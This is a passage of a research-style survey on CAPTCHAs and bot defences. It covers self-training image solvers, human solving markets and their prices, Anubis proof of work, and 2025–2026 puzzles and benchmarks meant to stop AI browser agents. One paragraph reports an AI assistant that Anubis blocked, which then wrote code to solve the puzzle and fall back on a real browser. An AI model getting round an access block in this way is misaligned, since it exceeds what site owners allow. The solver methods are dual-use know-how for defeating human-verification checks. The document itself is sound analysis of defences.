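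The fast model runs on each picture first, and the slow model takes over if the fast one's confidence is low or the puzzle's target is an object it wasn't trained on. On a test set of 893 pictures showing 16 kinds of content, the fast model alone was right 75.5% of the time, the slow model 80.5%, and the combination 85.4%. The slow model ran on only 30% of the pictures. If every kind of content counts equally, however rare, the fast model's accuracy drops to 60%, but the combination's drops only to 84.2%. This measure matters because a defender can choose which pictures to show. The fast model wasn't trained on boats, taxis or tractors and scored zero on all three, so a website could have stopped it by using mostly those objects in its puzzles.

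The solver can use the slow model's answers to fill this gap permanently. Whenever the slow model labels a picture as a taxi, the solver can save the picture and label as a training example for the fast model. Retraining on taxis alone would make the fast model lose its ability to recognize other objects, so Salman and Bicakci mixed in an equal number of old examples of each kind of object it could already recognize. No person checked the labels, and 5 of the 28 taxi labels were wrong.

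A nine-picture grid typically contains three to five pictures of the target object. After training on five taxi pictures, or about one puzzle's worth, the retrained model recognised 86% of new taxis, and after ten it recognised 96%. For tractors, the figures were 74% and 84%. It recognised only 48% of new boats after five pictures. Most of the taxis were yellow saloon cars in a street, but the boats ranged from rowing boats to yachts, and a handful of examples could not cover that variety.

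These percentages are rough. Each is an average over ten trials, but the researchers had only 28 taxis, 20 tractors and 11 boats in total, and tested on five pictures at a time. Learning new kinds also made the fast model worse at the 13 it already knew. Its accuracy on those fell from 83.1% to 76.3% after training on five taxis, and to 65.9% after five boats. Used alone, the model would have gained overall from training on five taxis only if taxis made up more than about 7% of the pictures it had to name. The loss is probably smaller in the combined solver, because the slow model can catch some of the new mistakes. For taxis, the loss also halved with more examples.

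Salman and Bicakci left photographs cut into sixteen squares out of the self-training experiment. On these grids, the slow model located objects less precisely than a mid-sized specialised model, so its answers would have been poor training data. Sixteen-square grids made up two-thirds of all challenges in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's live sessions.

### Twelve rounds against altered images

A website can also defend itself against solvers by turning its pictures into adversarial examples, which contain small, calculated changes that lead an image classifier to the wrong answer while people notice little or nothing. *I'm Not a Human* (Sivakorn, 2016) listed such pictures among possible countermeasures to the 2016 solver, and *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* (Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2016) proposed a whole CAPTCHA based on them. Hossen and colleagues suspected that Google was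 already using some by 2020, though they could not confirm it.

In Salman and Bicakci's first experiment, a simulated defender changed each colour value in a picture by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, choosing the changes to mislead the published fast model. That model's accuracy fell from 83% to zero. The slow model, which works differently, fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%, so the slow model's labels for the altered pictures could be used to retrain the fast one. After training on about 1,800 pictures, roughly 200 puzzles' worth, the fast model recovered to 57% on altered pictures, and after nearly 11,000 it reached 65%. With perfect labels it would have reached 67% and 71%. Each puzzle took 17 seconds in the live test, so one computer would attempt 200 puzzles in about an hour, if the website let it continue.

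The second experiment repeated the contest over 12 rounds, which Salman and Bicakci describe as monthly. The defender knew the published model, its training data and the retraining procedure. In each round the defender trained a copy of the solver and calculated new alterations to fool that copy. The solver then received the altered pictures, obtained labels for them and retrained. Salman and Bicakci compared retraining on perfect labels with retraining on the slow model's labels, about 70% of which were right. They also varied whether the solver went through its training examples in the same order as the defender's copy, since a different order produces a slightly different model.

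| Labels for retraining | Training order | Average accuracy before retraining | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Same as the defender's copy | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| Perfect | Different | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Slow model, about 70% right | Same | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| Slow model, about 70% right | Different | 58.9% | 62.3% |

After retraining, every version of the solver recovered to between 60% and 64% on average, so perfect labels gave little advantage. Before retraining, the solver with imperfect labels did best, because the slow model's mistakes made it learn differently from the defender's copy, and changes calculated for the copy therefore had less effect on it. Those mistakes did lower its accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures.

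Each of the defender's new attacks lowered the solver's accuracy, in some rounds almost to zero, until the solver retrained. Even after retraining, accuracy on altered pictures stayed about 20 points below the fast model's original accuracy on normal ones. Passing uncertain pictures to the slow model raised the solver's accuracy before retraining from 58.2% to 70.2%. With the slow model's labels, retraining added only about four points to the average, because this solver mostly resisted the attacks and had less to recover from.

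It is hard to convert these figures into CAPTCHA pass rates. A program that was right on 85.4% of pictures, with independent errors, would get all nine right only 24% of the time. Yet the combined solver passed 87.9% of live puzzles at the first attempt. The laboratory test was harder because it required a choice among 16 kinds of content even when a picture contained several, while a real puzzle only requires deciding whether each picture shows one named object. The pass rate at 62% accuracy under attack may therefore be much higher than the same calculation would give, but nobody measured it.

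The simulated defender also used only one kind of countermeasure, aimed at one of the two models. A defender who knew about the slow model could try to mislead it too, and if that worked, it would damage both the labels and the solver's fallback. Real websites can also change the question, mark answers more strictly or limit the number of attempts. Nothing in the simulation depended on a round lasting a month, so it does not show whether a real attacker would retrain before the next change. The live sessions tested the combined solver on Google's demonstration page, without self-training or the simulated alterations.

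### How an automatic test trains its attacker

To train a recogniser, an attacker needs examples, labels and a way to check the results. A CAPTCHA supplies the examples, because it must produce a new challenge for anyone who asks. Researchers were using this supply long before Salman and Bicakci. The 2016 collection of 3,000 pictures came from reCAPTCHA, as did 2,100 of Hossen and colleagues' training images, and Plesner and colleagues' program gathered pictures as it worked. In 2026 a general model became able to provide the labels without a person.

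An attacker can check the labels against the website's automatic marking, which shows within seconds whether an answer passed. A pass on a nine-picture grid confirms most or all of the nine labels. Salman and Bicakci did not use these results to filter their training data, so they kept the slow model's wrong labels along with the right ones. An attacker who did filter could expect cleaner labels.

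This weakens the founders' hope of renewing the test whenever a program solves it. If a general model can already do the new task, the new challenges also become training data for the next fast solver. Keeping the code secret, as Google does with reCAPTCHA, makes little difference, because the service still supplies examples one at a time.

A website can slow this down. Sivakorn and colleagues recommended using a much larger pool of pictures and retiring each challenge after one use, which stops an attacker from memorising particular pictures but not from learning what a taxi looks like. Limiting attempts gives the attacker fewer examples and less feedback. The website can hardly hide the result, because legitimate visitors have to find out whether they got in. Asking for new kinds of object would force more retraining, but most people must be able to recognise them, and Google's range stayed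 narrow. Hossen and colleagues found 19 kinds in 2019, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb found 13 in 2026. The five most common kinds made up about three-quarters of challenges both times.

Self-training also needs a teacher that is usually right. On a task that general models still fail, most of their labels would be wrong and few of their answers would pass. The attacker could then pay people for labels. With perfect labels, about 200 puzzles brought the fast model back to 67%. Labeling 200 puzzles would cost 40 cents at the 2016 price of 0.2 cents an answer.

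## Paid solvers and proof of work

An attacker without a working solver can pay people to answer CAPTCHAs instead. The earliest case reported in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) was a job advertisement from September 2006, which drew bids of about one cent an answer. Solving services soon appeared and sold answers by the thousand. The attacker's program forwards each image to the service, a worker types the answer, and the program enters it on the website, usually within 20 seconds.

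### The market in 2010

Motoyama and colleagues studied the trade as both customers and workers. For about five months, they sent each of eight services a new image every five minutes and paid for the answers. The images came from reCAPTCHA and 25 popular websites. They also opened accounts on two of the sites where workers log in to receive images, and recorded more than 53,000. To avoid solving CAPTCHAs for spammers, they bought each answer from the service that had sent them the image. They also interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E.

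The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 answers, and $2 was common. At seven of the eight services, 86% to 89% of answers were correct. The median answer took 14 seconds. The largest service, Antigate, solved 27 to 41 images a second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working at once. In 2004, Goodman and Rounthwaite had used 2 cents as an upper bound on the cost of one answer, but by 2010 the cheapest services charged a tenth of a cent.

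Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 answers in 2007 to between 50 cents and $1. At 10 to 13 seconds an answer, the lower rates came to 14 to 36 cents an hour. To learn where the workers lived, the researchers sent out images asking, in 14 languages, for the current time. Of the replies that gave a time, 78% matched the time zone that includes China.

The services seldom used software, which cost almost nothing per answer but was expensive to write and soon stopped working. Mr. E had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time." The researchers calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to develop and was right 30% of the time would have to attempt more than 65 million CAPTCHAs before it became cheaper than people at 50 cents per 1,000. Websites could change their images long before that. When news of one reCAPTCHA solver came out in December 2009, reCAPTCHA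 had new images within six weeks.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is an economic obstacle more than a technical one. It cannot keep out a determined attacker, who can buy a million answers for as little as $1,000, but it lowers the attacker's profit by the price of each answer. It is effective against attackers who would earn less than that price from each answer.

### Why a perfect gap would not help

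Even if every person could pass a test and no program could, an attacker could still get in for 0.1 cents a time by paying someone to solve it. A correct answer shows that some person looked at the image, but not that this person is the one asking for the account.

When human labour is cheaper, a website also gains less from making its test harder for machines. If a person's answer costs 0.1 cents instead of 2 cents, Chellapilla and Simard's target for the machine pass rate rises from 0.01% to 0.2%.

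Designers can still raise the price attackers pay for human answers by making the test take longer. In December 2009 Microsoft put a new kind of CAPTCHA, called Asirra, on one of its websites. It asked visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Within six weeks a service called DeCaptcher was selling Asirra answers for $4 per 1,000, twice its normal price. Its workers took a median of 39 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for ordinary text CAPTCHAs, and got 46.5% right. The price was higher because the test took longer, and it would have taken honest visitors longer too.

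### Prices in 2026

Sixteen years later, prices have hardly changed. *Broken Gates*, by Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), lists seven services that charge between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 answers. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) gives $1 to $4 for the same number at human solving services, and Rijo's *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026) gives $1 to $2.99 as the advertised price of reCAPTCHA v2 answers at 2Captcha, one of the largest. In 2012, Antigate charged 70 cents to $1 for text CAPTCHAs, according to Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs*. Ousat and colleagues also tested their seven services on websites they had set up, running 100 trials for each service on each kind of CAPTCHA it supported and counting an answer only if the CAPTCHA's own provider accepted it. All seven passed every trial of reCAPTCHA v2, the version with image grids.

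How these services solve CAPTCHAs has changed more than what they charge. Jin, Huang and colleagues looked at five services in *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023). Four of them, including 2Captcha, advertised that people did all the work. By 2026, Rijo was describing 2Captcha's human workers as a fallback for automated recognition. Ousat and colleagues treat solving times under 10 seconds as a sign of automation. They received reCAPTCHA v2 answers from 2Captcha in 7 to 14 seconds and from two other services in 4 to 11 seconds. Three more services took 40 to 90 seconds, which would fit either human workers or software running a real browser. Customers send their requests in the same way whether people or software solve the CAPTCHAs.

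Commercial AI models are a much more expensive way to get answers. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free solver needs only electricity, but they also report that Halligan, the general solver that costs 2.4 cents a challenge, passes 60.7% of the time across 26 types of CAPTCHA, which works out to about 4 cents per pass. *COGNITION* (2025) estimated that commercial vision-language models cost under 10 cents per success on the types they handle well. Six harder types cost ten to a hundred times more, and the paper calls these economically unattractive to automated solvers. Attackers can still hire people to solve them, if people can do so quickly.

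| Year | Who or what answers | Source | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Mostly workers, eight services | Motoyama and colleagues | $1 to $20 |
| 2012 | Workers, one service | Boing Boing | $0.70 to $1 |
| 2025 | Commercial AI models, easier types | *COGNITION* | Under $100, successes only |
| 2025 | Halligan on a commercial AI model | Sivakorn and Gottlieb | $24, or about $40 counting successes only |
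| 2026 | Workers or software, seven services | Ousat and colleagues | $0.10 to $5 |
| 2026 | Free models on a laptop | Sivakorn and Gottlieb | Under 1 cent of electricity |

The services still charge a dollar or more for something a laptop can do for less than a cent. This may be partly because the price also covers upkeep, browsers that look genuine, and network addresses that the website has not blocked. Few customers may care about the price if it is tiny compared with what they earn.

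The 2010 argument against using software to solve CAPTCHAs is now much weaker for image grids. It assumed that a solver for each new CAPTCHA would cost $10,000 to develop, but a free general model that accepts any object name spreads that cost over every redesign it can handle.

### Two attacks at the same price

The table compares a spammer who opens free email accounts with a ticket reseller who gets round a limit on purchases. Motoyama and colleagues use an estimate that each spam message earns 0.001 cents on average, but they warn that it comes from a single study. If the email provider closes an account after 200 messages, passing one CAPTCHA is worth 0.2 cents to the spammer. If the reseller makes $5 on each ticket and passes one CAPTCHA per ticket, each pass is worth $5. The table includes only the cost of passing the CAPTCHA.

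| How the attacker passes | Cost per pass | Spammer, earning 0.2 cents | Reseller, earning $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free models on a laptop | Under 0.001 cents | Gains almost 0.2 cents | Gains almost $5 |
| Service at $1 per 1,000 | 0.1 cents | Gains 0.1 cents | Gains $4.999 |
| Service at $5 per 1,000 | 0.5 cents | Loses 0.3 cents | Gains $4.995 |
| Halligan, at $40 per 1,000 | 4 cents | Loses 3.8 cents | Gains $4.96 |

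Small changes in the price of CAPTCHA answers determine whether the spammer makes money. At $1 per 1,000 answers, the spammer breaks even at 100 messages per account, so a provider can make spamming unprofitable by closing accounts before they send that many. With a free solver, the break-even point drops below one message, so the CAPTCHA adds essentially no protection and the provider has to rely on its other defences.

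None of these prices would affect the reseller. To remove the profit, an answer would have to cost $5, or 5,000 times what the cheapest services charged in 2010. At 25 cents an hour, a worker would have to spend 20 hours on each answer for it to cost that much. Honest customers won't put up with a test anywhere near that long, whether or not machines can solve it.

### The case for charging anyway

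A CAPTCHA can still be worthwhile if it cheaply removes the least profitable attackers. Motoyama and colleagues recommend it as a first layer, backed by more expensive defences such as text-message checks and account closures. These need to take effect only when an attacker would otherwise start to make a profit, so most legitimate users never encounter them. Google was doing something similar in 2010, asking for a phone check only after a CAPTCHA and a sign of bulk use, such as several sign-ups from one address. The researchers heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, had become hard to buy at any price, probably mostly because of the phone check.

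There is also some evidence that the price reduced the number of attackers. Mr. E had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of the traffic. We would expect this if only efficient operations could afford the price, though many ordinary businesses also depend on a few large customers.

hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, made the strongest recent claim for them in a post of 23 February. It reported that total attack volume regularly falls by 70% to 90% on websites that install its paid product, even if they already had other protection. Its argument is that attackers now spread their requests over millions of home internet addresses, each of which makes only a few requests a day. A limit on requests per address misses them, whereas a CAPTCHA can charge for every request. The company says it also discards or changes a challenge quickly once programs start to solve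 it.

The argument about addresses is sound, but the figures come from hCaptcha, which sells the protection. The post doesn't include the number of websites or the period covered, and it has no comparison group. Websites often buy protection in the middle of an attack, and some of those attacks would have died down anyway. Others may have moved to a different website, which helps only hCaptcha's customer. The most profitable attackers may also continue even when attempts fall by 90%.

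Ousat and colleagues provide some independent support. Only two of the seven services they studied sold hCaptcha answers. On the harder of two settings, one passed every trial and the other passed 58%, and both took well over a minute. hCaptcha therefore slows attackers and leaves them fewer suppliers, but the two services charged no more than $2.99 per 1,000 answers.

### What honest visitors pay

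Most of the burden of a CAPTCHA falls on a website's visitors, who spend time solving it. When Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, introduced a replacement in 2022, it gave an average of 32 seconds per challenge, according to Rijo. At that rate, 1,000 challenges take people almost nine hours, which is worth $89 if their time is worth $10 an hour. A spammer can buy 1,000 reCAPTCHA answers from 2Captcha for between $1 and $2.99, so the time an honest visitor spends on each pass is worth 30 to 90 times what the spammer pays. The difference arises because the test requires human time, and the attacker can buy that time where it is cheapest.

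Failed attempts add to this. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) had 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each solve ten types of CAPTCHA then in use. Rijo reports that software passed the distorted-text types more often than people did, at close to 100% compared with between 50% and 84%. A person who passes half the time needs two attempts on average, and each takes as long as the last.

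Searles and colleagues compared people who were simply asked to solve CAPTCHAs with people who met them during a more natural task, such as opening an account, and found signs that the context changes how long solving takes. They also found that the types people disliked were not always the ones that took longest, so an average solving time can miss much of the annoyance. It also leaves out anyone who gives up. Some participants had started the main study without finishing it, so the researchers ran another study to count how many people abandon a task when a CAPTCHA appears.

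Many websites now show a puzzle only to visitors who look suspicious, and hCaptcha says most users of its paid products never see one. This reduces the total time people lose to puzzles but concentrates it on those with unusual browsers or shared IP addresses. Website owners notice the loss only when these visitors leave.

### Charging the computer

Proof of work requires the visitor's computer to do a calculation, without asking the visitor to do anything. Dwork and Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a way to fight junk email. For each message, the sender's computer would have to finish a moderately difficult calculation whose result the recipient could check almost instantly. Somebody writing a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer sending millions would need a great deal of computing time. In *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, Jakobsson and Juels later formally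 defined a proof of work as a demonstration that one has done a certain amount of computation within a specified time.

Proof of work does not rely on a difference in ability between people and machines, so better AI does not directly weaken it. Websites can raise the difficulty as computers get faster. But the computation must be too expensive for abusers and still affordable for everyone else, and there may be no level of difficulty that achieves both.

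In *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers used computing time stolen from other people's infected machines. The two answers were similar. Data from a large internet provider showed that, at this difficulty, significant numbers of legitimate senders could no longer send as much email as they did. Requiring a puzzle for each message is a poor way to separate spammers from honest people if some honest people send a lot of messages and spammers use other people's computers.

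### Anubis

Proof of work returned in January 2025 as a defence against AI scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train or supply AI models. Xe Iaso, a software developer, wrote Anubis after scrapers overwhelmed Iaso's personal server. Projects such as GNOME and FFmpeg soon adopted it.

Iaso explained in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* how it works. Anubis stands in front of a website and gives each new browser a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the string and calculates a hash, a fixed-length code that looks random, then tries other numbers until the hash begins with enough zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so

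expected number of attempts = 16^d

where d is the required number of zeros. Four zeros take 65,536 attempts on average. The server can check the result with a single calculation, and then gives the browser a cookie, a small file that admits it for a week.

Anubis tests what a visitor's software can do, as well as making it spend computing time on a calculation. In the launch post, Iaso argues that most AI scrapers cannot run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and that those that can usually lack the modern features Anubis requires. A scraper that solves the puzzle gets in, because by then it is in effect a browser. As scrapers improve, more of them can pass this test, however difficult the calculation is.

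Several administrators have found that Anubis works. One at kernel.org, the home of the Linux kernel, posting as monsieuricon, wrote after almost a week that it had cut the load "dramatically". Duke University Libraries began introducing it in June 2025 after finding that bots used up any extra server capacity. In November 2025, Brucker reported in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that Anubis was greatly reducing the load on attacked servers, but expected crawlers to start solving the puzzle once enough websites used it. None of these reports is a controlled measurement, though administrators are unlikely to be wrong about whether a server has stopped crashing.

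Anubis had kept crawlers out of Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Berlin, until August 2025, when some began to get past it and slowed the site badly, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*. On a Debian mailing list that month, a contributor named Andy noted that SourceHut, another code host, had evaluated Anubis and then chosen a tool that doesn't require JavaScript.

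Solving the puzzles costs a crawler almost no money. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, assumed that each of the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub represented one protected website. A free machine rented from Google could calculate about two million hashes a second, enough to earn a week's admission to all of them in six minutes. This assumes that the crawler keeps its cookies, which many crawlers may not do. But even if it solved a new puzzle for every page, the same machine could solve the puzzles for a million pages in less than nine hours.

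By July 2026 the programming effort had also become small. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (2026) describes how Zakaria asked an AI assistant to read a discussion on kernel.org. Anubis blocked the assistant, which then wrote a program that solves the puzzle directly and falls back on a real browser if that fails. This one-off programming had been most of the burden Anubis placed on a scraper's operator. Ousat and colleagues argue that a defence needs a cost that recurs with each attempt, since an attacker can spread a set-up cost over any number of later visits.

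### Scrapers and old phones

Zakaria also estimated how long the calculation takes a scraper and an honest visitor. A scraper's program might compute 50 million hashes a second, and JavaScript in the visitor's browser half a million. For illustration, the last column below adds an old phone, assumed to run at a fifth of the browser's speed.

| Zeros required | Average attempts | Scraper's program | Browser | Old phone |
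|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.001 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.3 seconds | 34 seconds | Nearly 3 minutes |

The visitor with the old phone waits longer than the scraper at every difficulty level. Raising the difficulty does not help, since each additional zero multiplies everyone's work by 16. If the puzzle is hard enough to take the scraper a third of a second, the phone's owner will probably leave before the phone solves it. The real ratio depends on the hardware. Ormandy's free machine was only about four times as fast as Zakaria's browser, but a company that trains AI models has better machines.

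The scraper can also use the cookie from one solved puzzle to fetch thousands of pages in a week, while a visitor may solve a puzzle to read a single message. People on text-only browsers, or on machines too old for a current browser, cannot solve the puzzle at all. Iaso acknowledged this at the launch and was unhappy about it.

For most people, Anubis is much less of a burden than a CAPTCHA. Zakaria puts the wait at 1 to 5 seconds with four zeros, including loading the page, compared with Cloudflare's estimate of 32 seconds for a CAPTCHA. Nobody knows how many Anubis puzzles are solved, but if people solved ten million a day at 2 seconds each, they would together spend about 230 years waiting every year.

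A forum commenter quoted the project's blog post *Sometimes CPU cores are odd* as saying that proof of work "may have been a mistake". Iaso still went on to improve it, announcing in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* a version with a calculation that needs a lot of memory as well as processing. Such calculations reduce the advantage of very fast processors. WebAssembly lets browsers run code at closer to full speed, which should narrow the difference in speed between a browser and a scraper's own program. A website will still have to set the difficulty low enough for the weakest device it wants to admit, and old phones have little memory as well as slow processors.

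## Puzzles designed to stop AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Websites that rely on proof of work have stopped looking for tasks that only people can do, but several research groups have continued. Their results test the founders' hope that defenders can replace each CAPTCHA once programs solve it. The new puzzles have to stop agents, which are AI models that operate a browser by themselves over many steps. An agent typically receives a screenshot of the page, chooses an action such as a click or a drag, and looks at the result.

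### Agents and people in 2025

Halligan, the solver that passed 60.7% of the time across 26 types of CAPTCHA, had no training on any of them. Teoh and colleagues published it in 2025 and ran it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Salman and Bicakci report that its pass rate fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when the page contained distractions such as visual noise or advertising banners.

In May 2025, Luo, Li and colleagues published *Open CaptchaWorld*, a set of 225 puzzles of 20 types. They left out distorted text and simple picture recognition, which they considered solved. The puzzles include adding up dice, swapping two squares to complete a line on a bingo board, and clicking icons in a given order. People passed 93.3% of the time. The best of nine agents, which ran on OpenAI's o3, passed 40.0% of the time, and the other eight passed between 5% and 25%.

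The gap is 53 points, but the agents' scores are rough. Each agent attempted the 20 types once, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each run had 20 puzzles. If so, o3 passed eight, and its true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

Part of the gap also came from the software around the models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, ran three models from the first half of 2025 on the same puzzles. The models passed 20% to 25% of the time with standard agent software and about 46% with the group's own software. The new software makes the model list every object in the picture, with an exact count and rough positions, before it chooses an action. Without that step, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.2% instead of 46.8%. Better software therefore closed about a third of the distance to the human score without any change to the models. A defender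 who tests a new puzzle only on standard agents will overestimate the gap.

### Twenty-seven new kinds of puzzle

Newer models soon passed some of the older puzzles easily. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed the animal-selection puzzle every time, and that leading models passed the bingo puzzle 80% to 90% of the time. The paper did not report a new average for all 20 puzzle types, and some of the others may have remained harder for the models.

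They explain that the bingo puzzle breaks down into short steps that an agent can check one by one. The agent takes a screenshot, writes out the board as rows of text, tries swaps until one completes a line, and clicks two squares. They therefore looked for puzzles that are hard to break down this way, and designed 27 kinds around five weaknesses of current agents.

| Weakness | Example of a puzzle that targets it |
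|---|---|
| Working out the structure of a scene | Find the mirror images that do not match the original |
| Combining evidence over time | Pick the clouds of moving dots that trace the same solid shape |
| Exact counting | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Remembering intermediate results | Choose the cube that a flat pattern would fold into |
| Turning a decision into the right mouse action | Drag pieces into place to complete a jigsaw |

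A script generates the puzzles and answers for 25 of the 27 kinds, so a website would never run out of new ones. People made the puzzles for the other two kinds by hand.

Liu and colleagues tested two groups of people. Participants with a computer science background passed 98.8% of 268 puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, about as long as Cloudflare's estimate for an ordinary CAPTCHA. Eight people without that background, aged from under 20 to over 80, passed 85.2% of 216 puzzles, and the oldest passed only two-thirds. The second group is small but more like the visitors to a typical website, who would find it a nuisance if a test rejected one attempt in seven. Some kinds of puzzle are also slow. Comparing views of a three-dimensional wire frame took the first group two minutes on average, and one of the animated jigsaws has to load about 9 megabytes of images.

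GPT-5.2 passed 8 of 135 puzzles (5.9%), and five other models averaged between 0.9% and 3.2%. The new puzzles had therefore widened the gap between people and agents, at least at the time of publication. It was 93 points for the first group of people and 79 for the second, compared with 53 in May 2025.

### Why an agent fails at a jigsaw

In one recorded failure on a jigsaw-like puzzle, the agent scrolled around the page, assessed the puzzle, and clicked "Submit" at its sixth step without dragging any pieces, although it had been looking at the right part of the page. Much the same routine would have been enough on a bingo board, where the visitor looks, decides and clicks.

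To complete a jigsaw, an agent has to

1. work out that the pieces move,
2. decide where each one belongs,
3. start and end every drag at accurate enough coordinates,
4. look again after each move, because the page has changed, and
5. submit only when the picture is complete.

A single uncorrected mistake fails the whole puzzle. If an agent placed each of nine pieces correctly 90% of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish only 39% of puzzles (0.9^9). People also misplace pieces, but they notice and move them.

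More reasoning hardly helps an agent that never drags anything. Raising Gemini 3 Flash from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its average score across all 27 kinds of puzzle from 0.6% to 3.2%. This counts against the Open CaptchaWorld study's suggestion that agents do badly because they overthink, as when o3 counted five steps in a puzzle where a person counted three. If overthinking were the cause, more reasoning should have lowered the score.

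Claude Opus 4.5 completed three of the five ordinary jigsaws it attempted, while the other five models completed none. No model completed a jigsaw with moving pictures.

### What the low scores depend on

Liu and colleagues kept a kind of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of 20 trial puzzles and people passed more than 90% of ten. Gemini 3 Flash's low score was therefore partly a result of this selection. The other models' scores are more informative, though models trained on similar data are likely to share weaknesses.

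The scores also depend on the agent software. Six of the 27 kinds of puzzle hide a shape in visual noise so that it is visible only while it moves. The agents scored near zero on these, but they worked from still screenshots, which do not show the shape, so we can infer little about how a model would do with video.

The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro read the code behind each kind of puzzle and write one hint for the agent about how to approach it. With these hints, Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 3.2% to 6.4%. Almost all of the gain came from one kind, in which the visitor has to click red dots as they appear, where the pass rate rose from 15% to 100%. The founders of CAPTCHA required that a test remain secure even if its code is public, and the red-dot puzzle, one of 27 kinds, failed that requirement completely. If a website chose among the kinds at random, an attacker who could solve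 only the red dots would still pass one time in 27, or 3.7% of the time.

Liu and colleagues argue that attacks would be "financially ruinous" whatever an attacker's computing budget, but their figures don't support this for every model. GPT-5.2's 135 attempts cost $3,122, or about $390 per pass. Gemini 3 Flash's 519 attempts cost $6.50 and produced 14 passes, or 46 cents per pass. That would ruin the spammer who earns 0.2 cents per account, but hardly affect the ticket reseller who makes $5 on each pass. Both could hire people instead. Paid workers solved Asirra's cat-and-dog puzzles for only 0.4 cents each, even though those puzzles took them longer than the new ones took Liu and colleagues' first group.

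### Correct answers that the page rejects

A website can also check how a visitor reached the answer. In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and ordered clicking, in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). To make the test harder, they then surrounded the puzzles with ordinary web content and decoy buttons, made five of the puzzle types themselves harder, and, for eight types, recorded the visitor's actions and rejected correct answers if those actions looked suspicious. For example, a visitor would fail if the slider jumped straight to its target, or if every click landed at the same offset from its target.

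| Model | Ten types, clean page | Ten types, cluttered page | Five types, normal → hard | Eight types, answer only → with action checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% → 62.0% | 88.0% → 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% → 24.0% | 71.3% → 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% → 37.0% | 65.8% → 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 47.0% → 9.0% | 51.0% → 11.3% |

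The other four models averaged between 9% and 35% on clean pages. Clutter did less harm to the models than it had done to Halligan in the worst case. GPT-5.4's average did not fall, and its score on sliders rose from 68.5% to 100%. Decoy buttons probably didn't make sliders easier, so differences this large on a single puzzle type may be partly noise.

Action checks had by far the largest effect on the strongest model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of sliders when only the answer counted and 10% when the movement counted too. It usually put the slider in the right place but did not move it the way a person would. This gap differs from the perceptual one that earlier CAPTCHAs used, because the agent's software may be able to change its movements without the model learning to see anything new.

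Song and colleagues reported no human scores for HLL, so we cannot calculate the gap between people and agents. Human scores matter most for the action checks, because some people also drag in odd ways or repeat the same mistake, and a check that catches agents may reject those people too.

Four months later, largely the same researchers tested newer models on nine types of puzzle in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They included action checks and decoy buttons, and used the harder version of a puzzle where one existed. They ran each model with MobileAgent, an existing agent program, and with their own, SolveBind, which tracks what the agent has already worked out and stops it from repeating failed actions.

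| Model | June, eight types | October, MobileAgent | October, SolveBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.3% | 11.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 61.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The June and October columns are not strictly comparable, but the October puzzles look harder if anything. In October, newer models clearly did better. With MobileAgent, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the pass rate from 11% to 67%, and replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 raised it from 39% to 61%. Better software also helped most models, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from 42% to 77%, though it slightly lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6. SolveBind may suit the checks better than MobileAgent does, because the same researchers wrote both SolveBind and the checks.

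The action checks also rejected fewer correct answers. GPT-5.5 with MobileAgent failed 30 of 90 puzzles, but in 13 of those it gave the right answer and the page rejected its actions. Without the checks, it would have passed 81% of the puzzles instead of 67%. In June, the checks had lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 64 points.

### Models that can describe a target but not click on it

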